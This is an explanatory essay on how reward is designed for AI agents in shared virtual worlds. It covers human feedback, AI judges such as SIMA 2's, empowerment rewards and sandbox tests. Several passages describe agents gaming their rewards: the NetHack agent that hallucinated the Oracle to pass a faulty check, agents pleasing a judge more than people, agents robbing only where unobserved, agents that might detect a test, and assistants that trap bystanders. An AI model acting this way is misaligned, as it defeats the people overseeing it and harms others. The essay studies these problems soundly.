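After the second round, the agent did better than the people who played the same role. The improvement took 121,000 episodes for one type of task, and early attempts to improve object naming in the same way were less successful. In general, the method improved the agents' movement more than their answers to questions.

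### Scripted rewards and human rewards

The Playhouse also had six tasks that a program could score, such as counting objects or putting one named object next to another. The team trained some agents on these tasks with the program's score as their reward, and these agents did well on them.

The Interactive Agents Team then gave agents 162 situations from earlier sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent, and had people judge the results. The agents trained on scripted rewards did poorly, while those trained on human feedback did significantly better than imitation agents. The team suggests that the agents trained on scripted rewards could not handle the variety of people's requests.

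This is a useful warning about testing agents only on what a program can measure. But it doesn't show that human reward is better in itself, because the two groups also practised different tasks, one with six types of instruction in artificial language and the other with a huge variety of instructions from real people. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed a program that could score that whole variety, and they had used human reward because such a program is hard to write.

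### What the marks miss

The team acknowledges that a reward model is reliable only for behaviour close to what the raters have seen, and training leads the agent to do things that nobody has rated. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes an agent whose predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed after researchers stopped updating the reward model. People therefore have to keep giving feedback while the agent improves, as they did for the towers.

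Another limitation is that people may notice immediate progress but miss long-term value. The method also treats every mark as equally important. If people usually mark an action as a step backwards, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal. On the island, a rater who had asked for wood might give agent A a negative mark each time it used some for the bridge. The model would learn that building bridges is a mistake, although the bridge leads to better trees.

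The Playhouse raters also watched each recording from the solver's point of view. This helps them check whether the solver followed an instruction, but makes it hard to notice how it affected somebody in another room. A shared world would probably need raters who can see more than the agent does and who return later to find out whether the bridge was useful. Even then, an agent could win their approval through flattery.

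### Later methods

Researchers have since tried to get more out of each human judgement. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in the console game *Bleeding Edge*, then used a reward model to teach it to prefer one of three launch pads. The reward model started from the network that had learned to play, and it needed about 100 comparisons to predict more than 90% of preferences correctly. They estimate that a person could make that many in less than an hour.

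That is far less feedback than in the Playhouse, but the task was also much simpler. The preferences came from a fixed rule, which favoured the chosen pad and then the shortest route, so they weren't affected by boredom or changes of mind, as those of the people in LambdaMOO could be.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people watch two clips, choose the better one and select reasons for their choice. The reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons, and training combines its reward with the ordinary reward for the task. On the island, this could help a designer distinguish approval of a bridge from approval of a compliment, provided that people know why they approved.

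*World Potential Model* (2026) also rewards progress towards a goal, but estimates that progress from a model's existing knowledge of the world. It can distinguish an agent that keeps its progress from one that loses it and recovers. Suppose two agents both reach a progress value of 1 and finish there, but one falls to 0 in between. If ρ, the method's weight on later moments, is 0.5, the steady agent scores 1 and the other scores 0.75. If ρ is 0, they score the same because the method ignores what happens later.

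Other researchers want agents to learn from people during ordinary use, as Cobot did. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains chatbots on users' conversations, including corrections users make in their own words, and reports clear improvements for individual users. It predicts much larger gains from a system that keeps learning after release, but its experiments used a fixed collection of conversations. Conversations also leave out much of what matters in a shared world, where an agent may annoy somebody who isn't talking to it.

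In some recent virtual-world systems, people choose the tasks and software scores the results. *MineNPC-Task* (2026), a set of tests for Minecraft agents, collected requests that experienced players made while playing alongside an agent, and turned them into reusable tasks with simple automatic checks. Such a check could confirm that the agent delivered ten logs, but it would not detect that the agent had destroyed somebody's hut unless the designer had included a test for that.

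*SIMA 2* (DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) still uses the Playhouse as one of its training worlds, along with several commercial games. Sessions in which one person instructs another now provide examples for the agent to imitate. For reinforcement learning, people explored the games and suggested tasks, and the agent earned reward when a program confirmed that it had completed a task or answered a question correctly. For tasks that no program could easily check, five people judged each video, but only to test the agent.

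SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human performance, both on tasks that people judged and on tasks that programs judged. This suggests that scripted rewards can produce agents that people rate well, if people supply enough varied tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because SIMA 2 also started from Gemini, a much more capable model than its predecessor's.

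In worlds where no program can check success, the SIMA Team has Gemini watch the agent and score it from 0 to 100. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings. This lets people's judgements shape the reward without requiring them to mark five million moments.

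## The view that an AI model should set the tasks and judge them

Human judgement is too slow and expensive for an open-ended world, where people can invent a new kind of task every few minutes. In the Playhouse, all the extra feedback on building towers taught agents only that one kind of task. A program can score attempts very cheaply, but somebody has to write a separate check for each task.

An AI judge is a general-purpose AI model that scores an agent's behaviour according to instructions. The designer writes the instructions once, and the judge can apply them to any task that someone can describe in words. The SIMA Team calls this a "universal reward function". If another model invents the tasks, as in OMNI-EPIC, the agent need never run out of tasks to practise.

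The argument depends on a task being easier to judge than to do. Most people can tell whether a bridge is good without being able to build one, and something similar seems to hold for AI models. Without training on game controls, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the SIMA Team's tasks and Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Despite these low scores, the team could still use Gemini as a judge.

### A reward from game messages

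In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied an early version of this idea to NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. They used text instead of video. NetHack shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers gave pairs of these messages to a language model, Llama 2, and asked it to choose the better one or neither. They then trained a reward model to predict these choices, with the same Bradley-Terry formula as in the Playhouse, and used its scores as the agent's reward.

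An agent could have earned a lot of this reward by opening and closing one door, so the researchers reduced it each time a message came back:

r = u / N^β

Here u is the reward model's score for the message, N is how many times the message has appeared in the episode, and β sets how fast the reward shrinks. If β is 1, a message that scores 0.9 earns 0.9 the first time, 0.45 the second and 0.3 the third. Messages that score below a threshold earn nothing.

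Agents trained only on this reward got a higher game score than agents trained on the game score. The agents trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon, where the points were, before they were strong enough to survive there. The others stayed alive longer and fought more monsters. The researchers could also change what the agents did by adding a sentence to Llama 2's prompt. When they told it to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the agents collected about twice as much.

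The method went wrong when Klissarov and colleagues combined this reward with an extra reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time, yet it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, then killed and ate it, which makes the player hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent stayed near a monster without attacking it, and if it lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle and the game software recorded the task as complete.

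The faulty check was in the game software, so the agent did not fool a language model. Llama 2's preferences still contributed, because they taught the agent the survival skills the trick required. Agents rewarded only for finding the Oracle never discovered the trick. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that seem harmless separately can produce bad behaviour together. A designer who adds an AI judge to existing rewards therefore has to test the combination.

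### How SIMA 2 learned to play

SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, receives the screen image and an instruction. It responds with key presses, mouse movements and text, and has no access to the game's internal data. Its training had three stages.

The first was imitation. People played the games while software recorded the screen and their actions. Some played freely and described afterwards what they had done. Others played in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so that every instruction came before the actions it led to. SIMA 2 started as a Gemini Flash-Lite model and learned to reproduce these actions. The recordings contained no reasoning, so Gemini Pro wrote some for a small number of good examples, along with remarks the agent might make to the user.

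The second stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that programs could check. People suggested most of the tasks, and each one began from a saved point in a game. The team removed any task that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed.

Such programs can check only some of what people ask for. Commercial games don't usually give access to their internal state, so the team's tests in those games rely on things like on-screen text. A program can easily detect a message saying that the player has crafted an axe, but no message appears when a wall is straight or a hut is in a sensible place.

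### Gemini as task setter and judge

The third stage, self-improvement, uses Gemini in place of both the people who suggested tasks and the programs that checked them. It repeats four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from where it is.
2. The agent tries.
3. Another Gemini model, the judge, receives the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
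4. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience, and the agent trains on it.

The judge follows a rubric, a written guide to what deserves marks. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. If two agents both put out a campfire, the one that wandered round the village first should get a lower score. The task setter can also use the scores to give the agent more practice at what it does badly.

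The team calibrated the rubric against people's choices between two attempts at the same task, using a small set of recordings.

Matching a judge's scores to people's preferences fixes the order of the scores better than their level. Suppose a person prefers one attempt to another. A judge that scores them 80 and 60 matches that preference, and so does one that scores them 40 and 20. If the threshold for success lies between 40 and 60, the first judge counts both attempts as successes and the second counts neither. To check the threshold, a designer also needs people to say whether each attempt succeeded. The SIMA Team did collect such judgements, but it describes the calibration in terms of preferences.

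### Results in ASKA and Genie 3

The team tested self-improvement in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that SIMA 2 had not been trained on. It suited the test because it only came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data was less likely to contain much about it. It is also hard for beginners. People who had played other games but not ASKA succeeded at roughly 32% of a sample of tasks on their first attempts.

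The researchers began with a fixed list of tasks written by people, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter and opening the menu of the workshop hut. At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

But these scores came from the same judge that had supplied the reward. The agent may have become better than the experienced players, or it may have learned what the judge rewards. For instance, people look around and change their minds, so they could score lower under a rubric that rewards directness.

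A second test in ASKA gives better evidence. This time the task setter chose what the agent practised, and it focused heavily on the crafting menu, which SIMA 2 had found difficult. A person then instructed the trained agent step by step through the early part of the game. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This measure of progress doesn't rely on the judge, because the game only lets a player build a shelter after completing the steps that lead to it.

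The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a description or picture and changes it as the player moves. The case for an AI judge is strongest in these generated worlds, because they have no list of objects or positions that a program could check. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes where it hadn't practised. Again, all the scores came from the judge, and most tasks only required the agent to find its way to something.

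According to the SIMA Team, the cycle lets the agent improve, without human demonstrations or intervention, at tasks it had failed. This is true of the practice itself, but people still supplied the recordings from which SIMA 2 first learned to play, the preferences behind the rubric, the fixed list of tasks and the instructions in the final test. Neither people nor other learning agents shared the world with SIMA 2 while it learned, whereas the capture-the-flag agents trained in a population of 30. SIMA 2's results therefore show that an AI judge can teach an agent to carry out instructions, but they provide no evidence about how such an agent treats others.

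### Scoring each remark in a conversation

An AI judge can also score social behaviour. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in SOTOPIA, a text environment where two agents converse, each with a private goal such as getting a good price. At the end, GPT-4o scores each agent on how far it achieved its goal and, separately, on things such as maintaining the relationship, gaining knowledge and keeping secrets.

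One score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks helped. GPT-4o therefore reads the finished conversation again and gives every remark a share of the credit, between 0 and 1. The reward for remark t is

rₜ = G × Aₜ

where G is the score for the conversation and Aₜ is the remark's share. If G is 9, a remark with a share of 1 earns 9 and one with a share of 0.5 earns 4.5. The shares don't have to add up to 1, so several good remarks can all earn full credit.

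Yu and colleagues do this separately for the goal, the relationship and knowledge, rescale each set of rewards to run from 0 to 1, and take the average. Here is an invented negotiation over wood on the island:

| Remark | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the other agent is building | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Offers to carry logs in return for a share | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
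| Threatens to block the bridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

If only the goal counted, the reward for the threat would be as large as the reward for the offer. With the average, it is still half as large.

During training, the agent needs a reward before the conversation is over, so a reward model learns to predict these averages from the conversation so far. The agent, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B), first learns to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o. It then uses reinforcement learning to make remarks that the reward model scores highly.

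The trained agent scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goal in 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the other speaker. GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the same role. On the full set of 90 scenarios, the trained agent scored 8.31 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42.

Further tests on the difficult scenarios, with a different partner, show which parts of the method mattered. An agent that only imitated GPT-4o scored 6.76. Rewarding every remark with the score for the whole conversation reduced the agent's score to 5.61, while giving each remark its own share of the credit raised it to 7.21. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised it to 7.81. Agents rewarded only for the relationship achieved their goals about as well as agents rewarded only for the goal (7.24 against 7.21).

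Hindsight also made a large difference. When GPT-4o scored each remark without knowing how the conversation would continue, the trained agent reached only 6.69, slightly worse than imitation alone. In a shared world, a judge would probably also do better if it scored actions after seeing their consequences, but these can take much longer to appear than in a conversation.

### Shared blind spots

In SIMA 2's self-improvement, the agent, the task setter and the judge are all Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose Gemini confuses a rain collector with a barrel. The task is to go to the rain collector, the agent walks to a barrel, and the judge gives it full marks. The agent's score goes up, and nothing in the cycle would reveal the error.

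A designer can use a judge from another company or check the results with several judges. Yu and colleagues used five models as evaluators, and their agents improved according to all of them. The credit that different models assigned to each remark also correlated above 0.7. This makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the peculiarities of GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence against mistakes that all the models share, since they learned from much of the same text.

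Comparing the judge with people is a better test. Yu and colleagues had human raters score three agents for achieving their goals:

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by an earlier method, Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewarded for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewarded for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the improvement is genuine, and the human raters ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-4o. But the human scores show a smaller improvement overall. Between the first and second agents, GPT-4o's score rises by 0.37 and the human score by 0.39. Between the second and third, GPT-4o's score rises by 0.60 and the human score by only 0.09, so most of the apparent benefit of the extra rewards does not show up in the human scores.

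The judge was still of some use, since GPT-4o and the raters agreed well about which of the third agent's conversations had gone better, with a correlation of 0.87. The agent may have learned to make remarks that raise GPT-4o's scores more than people's, or people may use the top of the scale less readily. Either way, a designer who had only GPT-4o's scores would have overestimated the progress.

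### What the recording leaves out

Like the Playhouse raters, SIMA 2's judge is given only a recording of the agent's own attempt. If agent A builds its bridge with planks from someone's hut, and the owner comes home after the recording ends, the judge cannot detect that anything is wrong.

A designer could give the judge recordings from the other participants or a log of who owned what. This is easier with an AI judge than with human raters, who would have to watch every extra hour of recording. These records still leave out what people think but don't say, and they help only if the judge checks for the right things. A rubric that penalises unnecessary actions might even discourage an agent from stopping to help someone, because helping was not part of the instruction.

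The task setter could cause similar problems. An instruction to gather all the nearby berries is achievable and easy to judge. It does no harm in a world with one player, but on a shared island someone else may need those berries for food. A task setter for a shared world would need to account for everyone's projects, and the judge would need to give low marks to an agent that completes a task it should have refused.

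### Calibration on a small sample

Like the Playhouse's reward model, a calibrated judge may become unreliable once training produces behaviour that nobody has rated. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a trick that the agent performs by accident in one of every 10,000 attempts. A calibration set of 200 recordings would have only about a 2% chance of including it. But once the agent earns a high score from the trick, training makes it more common, and it could become the agent's usual way of doing the task.

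An AI judge may be more robust than a reward model because its knowledge extends far beyond the recordings used to calibrate it, so it would probably recognise many failures that no rater had marked. Defenders can also point out that recalibration keeps people involved but takes far less of their time than marking every episode. After each round of training, the designer can take new recordings, have people compare a few hundred of them, and adjust the rubric if the judge's verdicts have drifted from their preferences.

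The new recordings should include the attempts that the judge scored highest, since a trick that fools the judge will tend to get a high score. In a shared world, the people comparing the recordings should include some who were affected by the results.

### Plans for worlds with people in them

SIMA 2's successors may face harder tests of this kind. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), announced in October, is a new version of the world generator with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. Agents could use it to practise moving among simulated people, but a judge's score would still be a guess about how real people would react. Other recent work, including *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) and *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), takes self-improvement from virtual worlds towards the physical world.

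DeepMind also plans to work in a world that people already share. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a partnership with the makers of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have traded, fought and formed alliances in a single universe since 2003. The research will start in an offline copy of the game, away from live players, and then move to a related game, EVE Frontier, to study how people and agents can coexist.

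Moufarek and Bolton want agents that can remember and plan over weeks, months or even years, but they don't specify a reward. SIMA 2's judge scores one attempt at one instruction, and the SIMA Team acknowledges that the agent has a short memory and struggles with long tasks. In EVE, a pilot could follow every instruction for a month and still ruin an alliance that other players had spent years building.

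## The view that agents should be rewarded for how they treat others

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, would judge the pilot in EVE by what happened to the alliance rather than by the instructions. They want a shared world to select agents for conduct that the other participants accept, and they expect ability as a by-product. An agent can hardly be a good companion in a demanding world unless it understands people, plans ahead and is competent enough to be useful.

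An agent can easily cheat, though, by standing on the beach all day and offending nobody, so the world also has to give agents some reason to act.

So far this view exists mostly as proposals. They differ over who judges the agent's conduct and what the agent gains by behaving well.

### A game that people enjoy sharing

In 2022 Encultured AI, a start-up led by Andrew Critch and Nick Hay, announced that it would build a multiplayer video game for testing AI systems. Many people would play it for fun, in many different ways, and researchers would let experimental agents join them. An agent might wreck what people had built, or change the culture of the game in ways they disliked. The company argued that if an agent ruined the fun for everyone, it probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world either. The company hoped to eventually challenge the leading AI laboratories to have their systems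 play "in a way that humans end up endorsing".

The words "end up" make this a stricter test than counting approval marks, because opinions can change. Someone who wanted agent A's wood might object at first but later be happy to use the bridge, while people who liked the flatterer might come to think less of it. These later judgments are rare, so they suit testing better than training.

Critch and Hay first considered paying people to take part, then decided to offer something people would want anyway. Encultured AI compared games with farming tools, social media, therapy, education and healthcare. It argued for games because players pay only for what they find fun, so the company could follow the market and still learn what people value. One reader replied that game companies have an incentive to make their games as addictive as possible.

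Another reader doubted that researchers would learn much from the test. Thousands of ordinary players would not hide that this was a game, so any agent with human-level intelligence would work it out. After that, researchers might learn nothing from its behaviour in the game about how it would behave elsewhere.

This objection matters more when an agent passes than when it fails. If an agent wrecks people's houses even though it may know they are testing it, that is a clear warning, but an agent that behaves well may be considerate or may just be careful because it suspects a test. People also accept things in a game that they would hate elsewhere, such as being shot. Critch and Hay planned to reward groups for finding ways to avoid violence, which might have brought the game's standards a little closer to ordinary ones.

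The company has since moved into healthcare. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offers patient advocacy and support for clinicians, and lists HealthcareAgents and BayesMed among its service names. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, explains that the company collects a patient's medical records, researches a health question and helps the patient prepare for a doctor's appointment. Critch wants to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines. Healthcare had come close to first in the founders' original comparison, but they passed it over mainly because privacy laws made the data hard to use.

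So the game proposal has to be judged on its reasoning. Part of that reasoning is a link between what players keep playing and what is good for them, which can be checked against a game that already mixes people with AI.

### What play time measures

PUBG: Battlegrounds puts dozens of players on one map, where each tries to stay alive the longest. By 2020 the game had so many experienced players that newcomers kept losing, and its makers began adding AI opponents to some matches. Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu's *Interlopers or Catalysts* (2026) studied what happened after the AI opponents were added.

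According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026), people spent about 50% more time in the game after it introduced AI opponents, and team play rose by about 28%. The makers had tuned these opponents to play slightly worse than the average person. Players knew some of the others in a match were AI but couldn't tell which. The researchers think winning more often made people more confident and more willing to play with friends. *Interlopers or Catalysts* found that the effects were stronger among novices, which fits this explanation.

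This looks like a success for anyone who wants agents that people enjoy having around. The rise in team play is especially encouraging, since most people value time with their friends. But the researchers measured how often, how long and with whom people played, not whether they were better off. Someone who goes from ten hours a week to fifteen may be having more fun or sleeping less.

The benefit also depended on concealment. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) describes the solution as letting AI play alongside people, as long as they don't know which players are AI. A beginner who beats three opponents feels differently about the win after learning that they were programs built to be beatable.

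In PUBG, people set the opponents' level of skill. If a designer instead rewarded agents for how long people play, the agents could discover on their own that losing convincingly and passing for human increase their reward. They might also discover more harmful methods, such as letting a player nearly win just before bedtime to keep them playing.

PUBG offers modes that admit only people, which suggests a better measure. A designer could label the agents and count how many players still choose to share a match with them. Those players would at least know what they were agreeing to, although people sometimes regret informed choices too.

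### A world where everyone may meet someone stronger

Encultured AI wanted people to judge conduct, while ozb, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested a world in which agents wouldn't benefit from behaving badly. It would contain agents of very different intelligence, all trained to survive and thrive. Each could safely assume that it would one day meet another much smarter than itself. Agents would have to cooperate to get the resources they needed to eat, so an agent that just stood on the beach would starve.

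The rewards would favour tit-for-tat with a bias towards cooperation. Tit-for-tat means cooperating at the first meeting and then copying whatever the other participant did last time. A group of weaker agents could also unite and defeat a stronger one. ozb hopes that agents would learn to respect those below them because they want respect from those above.

A small calculation shows when tit-for-tat makes helping worthwhile. Suppose that helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to whoever receives it, and that after each meeting there is a probability w that the same two participants meet again. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, an agent that always helps can expect a total of

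(3 − 1) + (3 − 1)w + (3 − 1)w² + … = 2 / (1 − w)

An agent that never helps gets 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore earns more if w is greater than 1/3. In general, w must be greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit.

Now suppose the partner is too weak to offer anything in return. Helping then lowers the agent's reward by 1 at every meeting, with no later gain however often the two meet. Reciprocity alone therefore gives an agent no reason to be kind to someone who can never return the help.

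ozb's answer depends on the other participants. If they punish whoever mistreats the weak, then mistreating the weak has a price. Say that robbing a weak agent brings in 5, and that the others take 20 from any robber they catch. Robbery loses money on average if they catch more than one robber in four, and makes money if they catch fewer. An intelligent agent would probably learn to tell which robberies they would notice. The reward would then have taught it to rob carefully, and the more intelligent the agent, the more often it would get away with it.

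The agent may also leave the world it trained in. If nobody in the new world is stronger and no coalition could stop it, the original reason for restraint is gone. The agent may still treat weaker participants well out of habit from training, without working out whether doing so still benefits it, much as people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. But the hide-and-seek agents could hardly reuse their own shelter-building skills, so it would be unwise to count on a habit surviving the move.

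People would also take part, and ozb wants agents to learn to detect and defeat newcomers who disturb the balance. An agent trained this way might mistake a person with unusual habits for such a newcomer. The ability to unite against a bully also lets agents collude against people.

ozb offered all this as a first thought and asked whether anybody had discussed it before. A reader pointed to an earlier proposal, in which agents would treat others well because they had come to care about them.

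### Testing whether an agent cares

That proposal is Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". A simulation sandbox, which Cannell calls a "simbox", is a sealed virtual world where researchers can watch agents without letting them out. Cannell considers an agent aligned to the degree that it steers the world in the direction others would if they could.

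An agent would grow up in roughly this order:

1. It starts out selfish, with a drive to explore and to gain control over its surroundings. This is where its ability comes from.
2. Living among others, it has to predict them in order to get by, so it learns what they want.
3. The designers connect what it has learned about others' wishes to its own goals.
4. By the time it is an adult, it acts for the sake of others.

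Step 3 is the hard one because nobody knows in advance where in a network the agent's model of other people's wishes will form. Cannell suggests training some agents first, locating that part of their networks, and using it as a template for finding its counterpart in new agents. In Cannell's account, evolution did something similar by linking crude inborn circuits to concepts that an animal learns later. Cannell presents this as a design sketch and warns that the change from selfish to altruistic could be tricky to balance.

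Researchers would then test how the agents turned out. Panels of human judges would watch situations in which an agent's choice matters a great deal to others and score that choice, and they could also inspect the agent's thoughts. The agents would never learn that anyone was judging them, and their training would not use the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

In the most elaborate worlds, one agent eventually wins magical powers. It can then give up its own life to bring all the others back to life and grant them lasting power, or it can rule the world forever and leave the others dead. Researchers could also copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would like to live in. Cannell compares this to an auction rule that charges each bidder for the harm their bid does to everyone else.

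The agents must know nothing about computers, which could teach them the idea of a simulation. The worlds therefore need magic to give the agents something to research and invent, including doomsday weapons. Cannell worries more about religion. If the agents come to believe in an afterlife where a god rewards kindness, they have a selfish reason to be kind, and the test can't show whether they would be kind without one. The designers would therefore have to create worlds with no gods, or with gods who don't judge people on how they treat others.

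Keeping the scores out of training removes the most direct way of gaming them, but researchers would still keep the designs that score well and drop the rest. Over many rounds, this would select for designs that look altruistic to the judges, much as the selection in capture the flag copied the stronger agents. It works far more slowly than reinforcement learning, which is an advantage.

A bigger problem for a shared world is that the simbox has hardly any people in it. Cannell thinks human players would bring their own motives, and would allow only some careful participation to get the first populations started. The agents would learn to be kind to one another, but simulated characters, unlike people, don't get tired after work or change the subject because they are embarrassed. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a collection of social games for testing agents, has the same limitation, since its other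 players are also artificial.

Cannell replies that the simbox tests a design rather than an individual agent. Once a design has proved altruistic in many different worlds, its makers would train a new agent of the same design on real human culture, which would take about one extra training run. But the agent that people meet would not have been tested itself, and it would have been trained in a different world from the agents that were.

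The secrecy would also be hard to arrange now. SIMA 2 began as a Gemini model, and such models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about simulations and AI tests. Cannell accepts that agents in a simbox must not learn from the internet, so a designer would have to give up the pretraining that made SIMA 2 so capable and train agents almost from scratch.

If the characters become enough like people to make the test convincing, what happens to them becomes harder to justify. Encultured AI promised that the characters in its game would not be capable of conscious suffering. Cannell proposes faking or avoiding pain where possible, and storing any agent of moral worth so that someone can revive it later.

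### Counting what someone can do

An agent that cares about others' goals first has to find out what those goals are, and the goals may change. Cannell therefore suggests that the agent could instead serve others' empowerment, meaning their ability to achieve whatever they turn out to want.

Empowerment has an exact definition. It is the maximum information that someone's actions can carry about their future state:

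E = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the state it leads to, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about the action from seeing the later state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. A person who always sits still may have plenty of empowerment, because empowerment depends on what they could do.

If every action has a certain result, the formula becomes very simple. Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Take someone in a room, look one move ahead, and count only which room they end up in:

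- With one exit, they can stay or leave. That makes two possible states, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- With four exits to four different rooms, they can stay or leave in four ways. That makes five states, and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.
- With every door locked, there is one state, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Unreliable doors add less empowerment. If the single exit sticks half the time, the person's empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.32. If somebody carries the person through a randomly chosen door, the person may end up in any of the rooms, but their empowerment is 0 because nothing they do affects which one.

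A designer who wants a helpful agent can reward it for raising someone else's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier assistants of this kind. The approach is attractive because the assistant can give a person more options to choose from without knowing or guessing what they are trying to do.

On the island, the bridge-builder, A, would earn this reward as soon as the bridge was up, even if nobody had crossed it yet, because a bridge adds places that people can reach. An agent that removed a bridge to study people's reactions would lose reward. The flatterer would get nothing for its compliments, since they don't change what anyone can do, and an agent that stood on the beach would get nothing either. None of the earlier rewards handles all four cases.

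Empowerment has its own faults as a reward. The formula counts a person's options but ignores how useful they are, so four exits to empty cupboards score higher than one exit to a hospital. It is also far too slow to calculate exactly in a complicated world, so designers have to use approximations that cover only the next few steps. If the assistant looks three steps ahead, a bridge adds nothing to the calculated empowerment of someone ten steps away from it.

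### Helping one person at another's expense

Those earlier assistants mostly served one person in a world with no other people. Yang and colleagues added a bystander. Their worlds are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, and simulated characters take the place of people. Each time the user or the bystander reaches a goal, that character scores a point and gets a new goal elsewhere. The assistant doesn't know either character's goal. Its reward at every step is the user's empowerment over the next three steps, which the researchers estimate from how the characters are likely to move rather than from the theoretical maximum.

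They compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. If the bystander had less empowerment over the whole episode with the trained assistant, they counted the bystander as disempowered. They also trained assistants with a different reward, for inferring the user's goal and helping with it. They tried both rewards with assistants of four kinds, in 100 random layouts for each kind. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost out:

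| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander wasn't part of the assistants' reward, so they had no reason to harm anybody. In one layout, an assistant that couldn't pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere on the grid, but left it there because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

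The 96% came from assistants that froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer. Assistants with the empowerment reward had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their estimate already assumed that it would wander. With that reward, the two most powerful kinds of assistant did the least harm, so giving an agent more power doesn't always make it more dangerous to bystanders. In the first two rows, the difference between the rewards could be due to chance.

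The experiment shows that the problem can arise without any ill will, and that it is common in small, crowded grids. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem would occur on a roomy island. An assistant that acts at random also shoves boxes around, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bystander would have been better off with no assistant. The bystander also never learned from what happened, whereas a real person would complain or move the box back.

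The natural remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

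Adding the two together doesn't always protect the bystander either. Suppose the user and the bystander each have a room with one exit, so each has 1 bit. By moving some boxes, the assistant can give the user four exits and leave the bystander with none. The user then has 2.32 bits and the bystander has 0, which raises the total from 2 bits to 2.32. The assistant therefore gets a higher joint reward for shutting the bystander in.

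A designer could prevent this by rewarding the agent for the lower of the two numbers, which falls from 1 to 0 when the bystander loses the exit. But on an island with several people, an agent with that reward would spend its time on whoever had the fewest options, even if it could do little for them and everyone else needed a bridge. It might therefore neglect the person who brought it along to help.

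## Whether the score can rise while behaviour gets worse

All six views give the agent a score that it learns to increase, but they disagree about how far a designer can trust that score. Researchers have seen agents raise every one of these kinds of score while behaving worse, even in settings with a single agent. Supporters of rewarding wins are partly right that the result of a game leaves little to argue about, and supporters of human judgement are partly right that people will notice when something has gone wrong.

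### When a proxy is safe to increase

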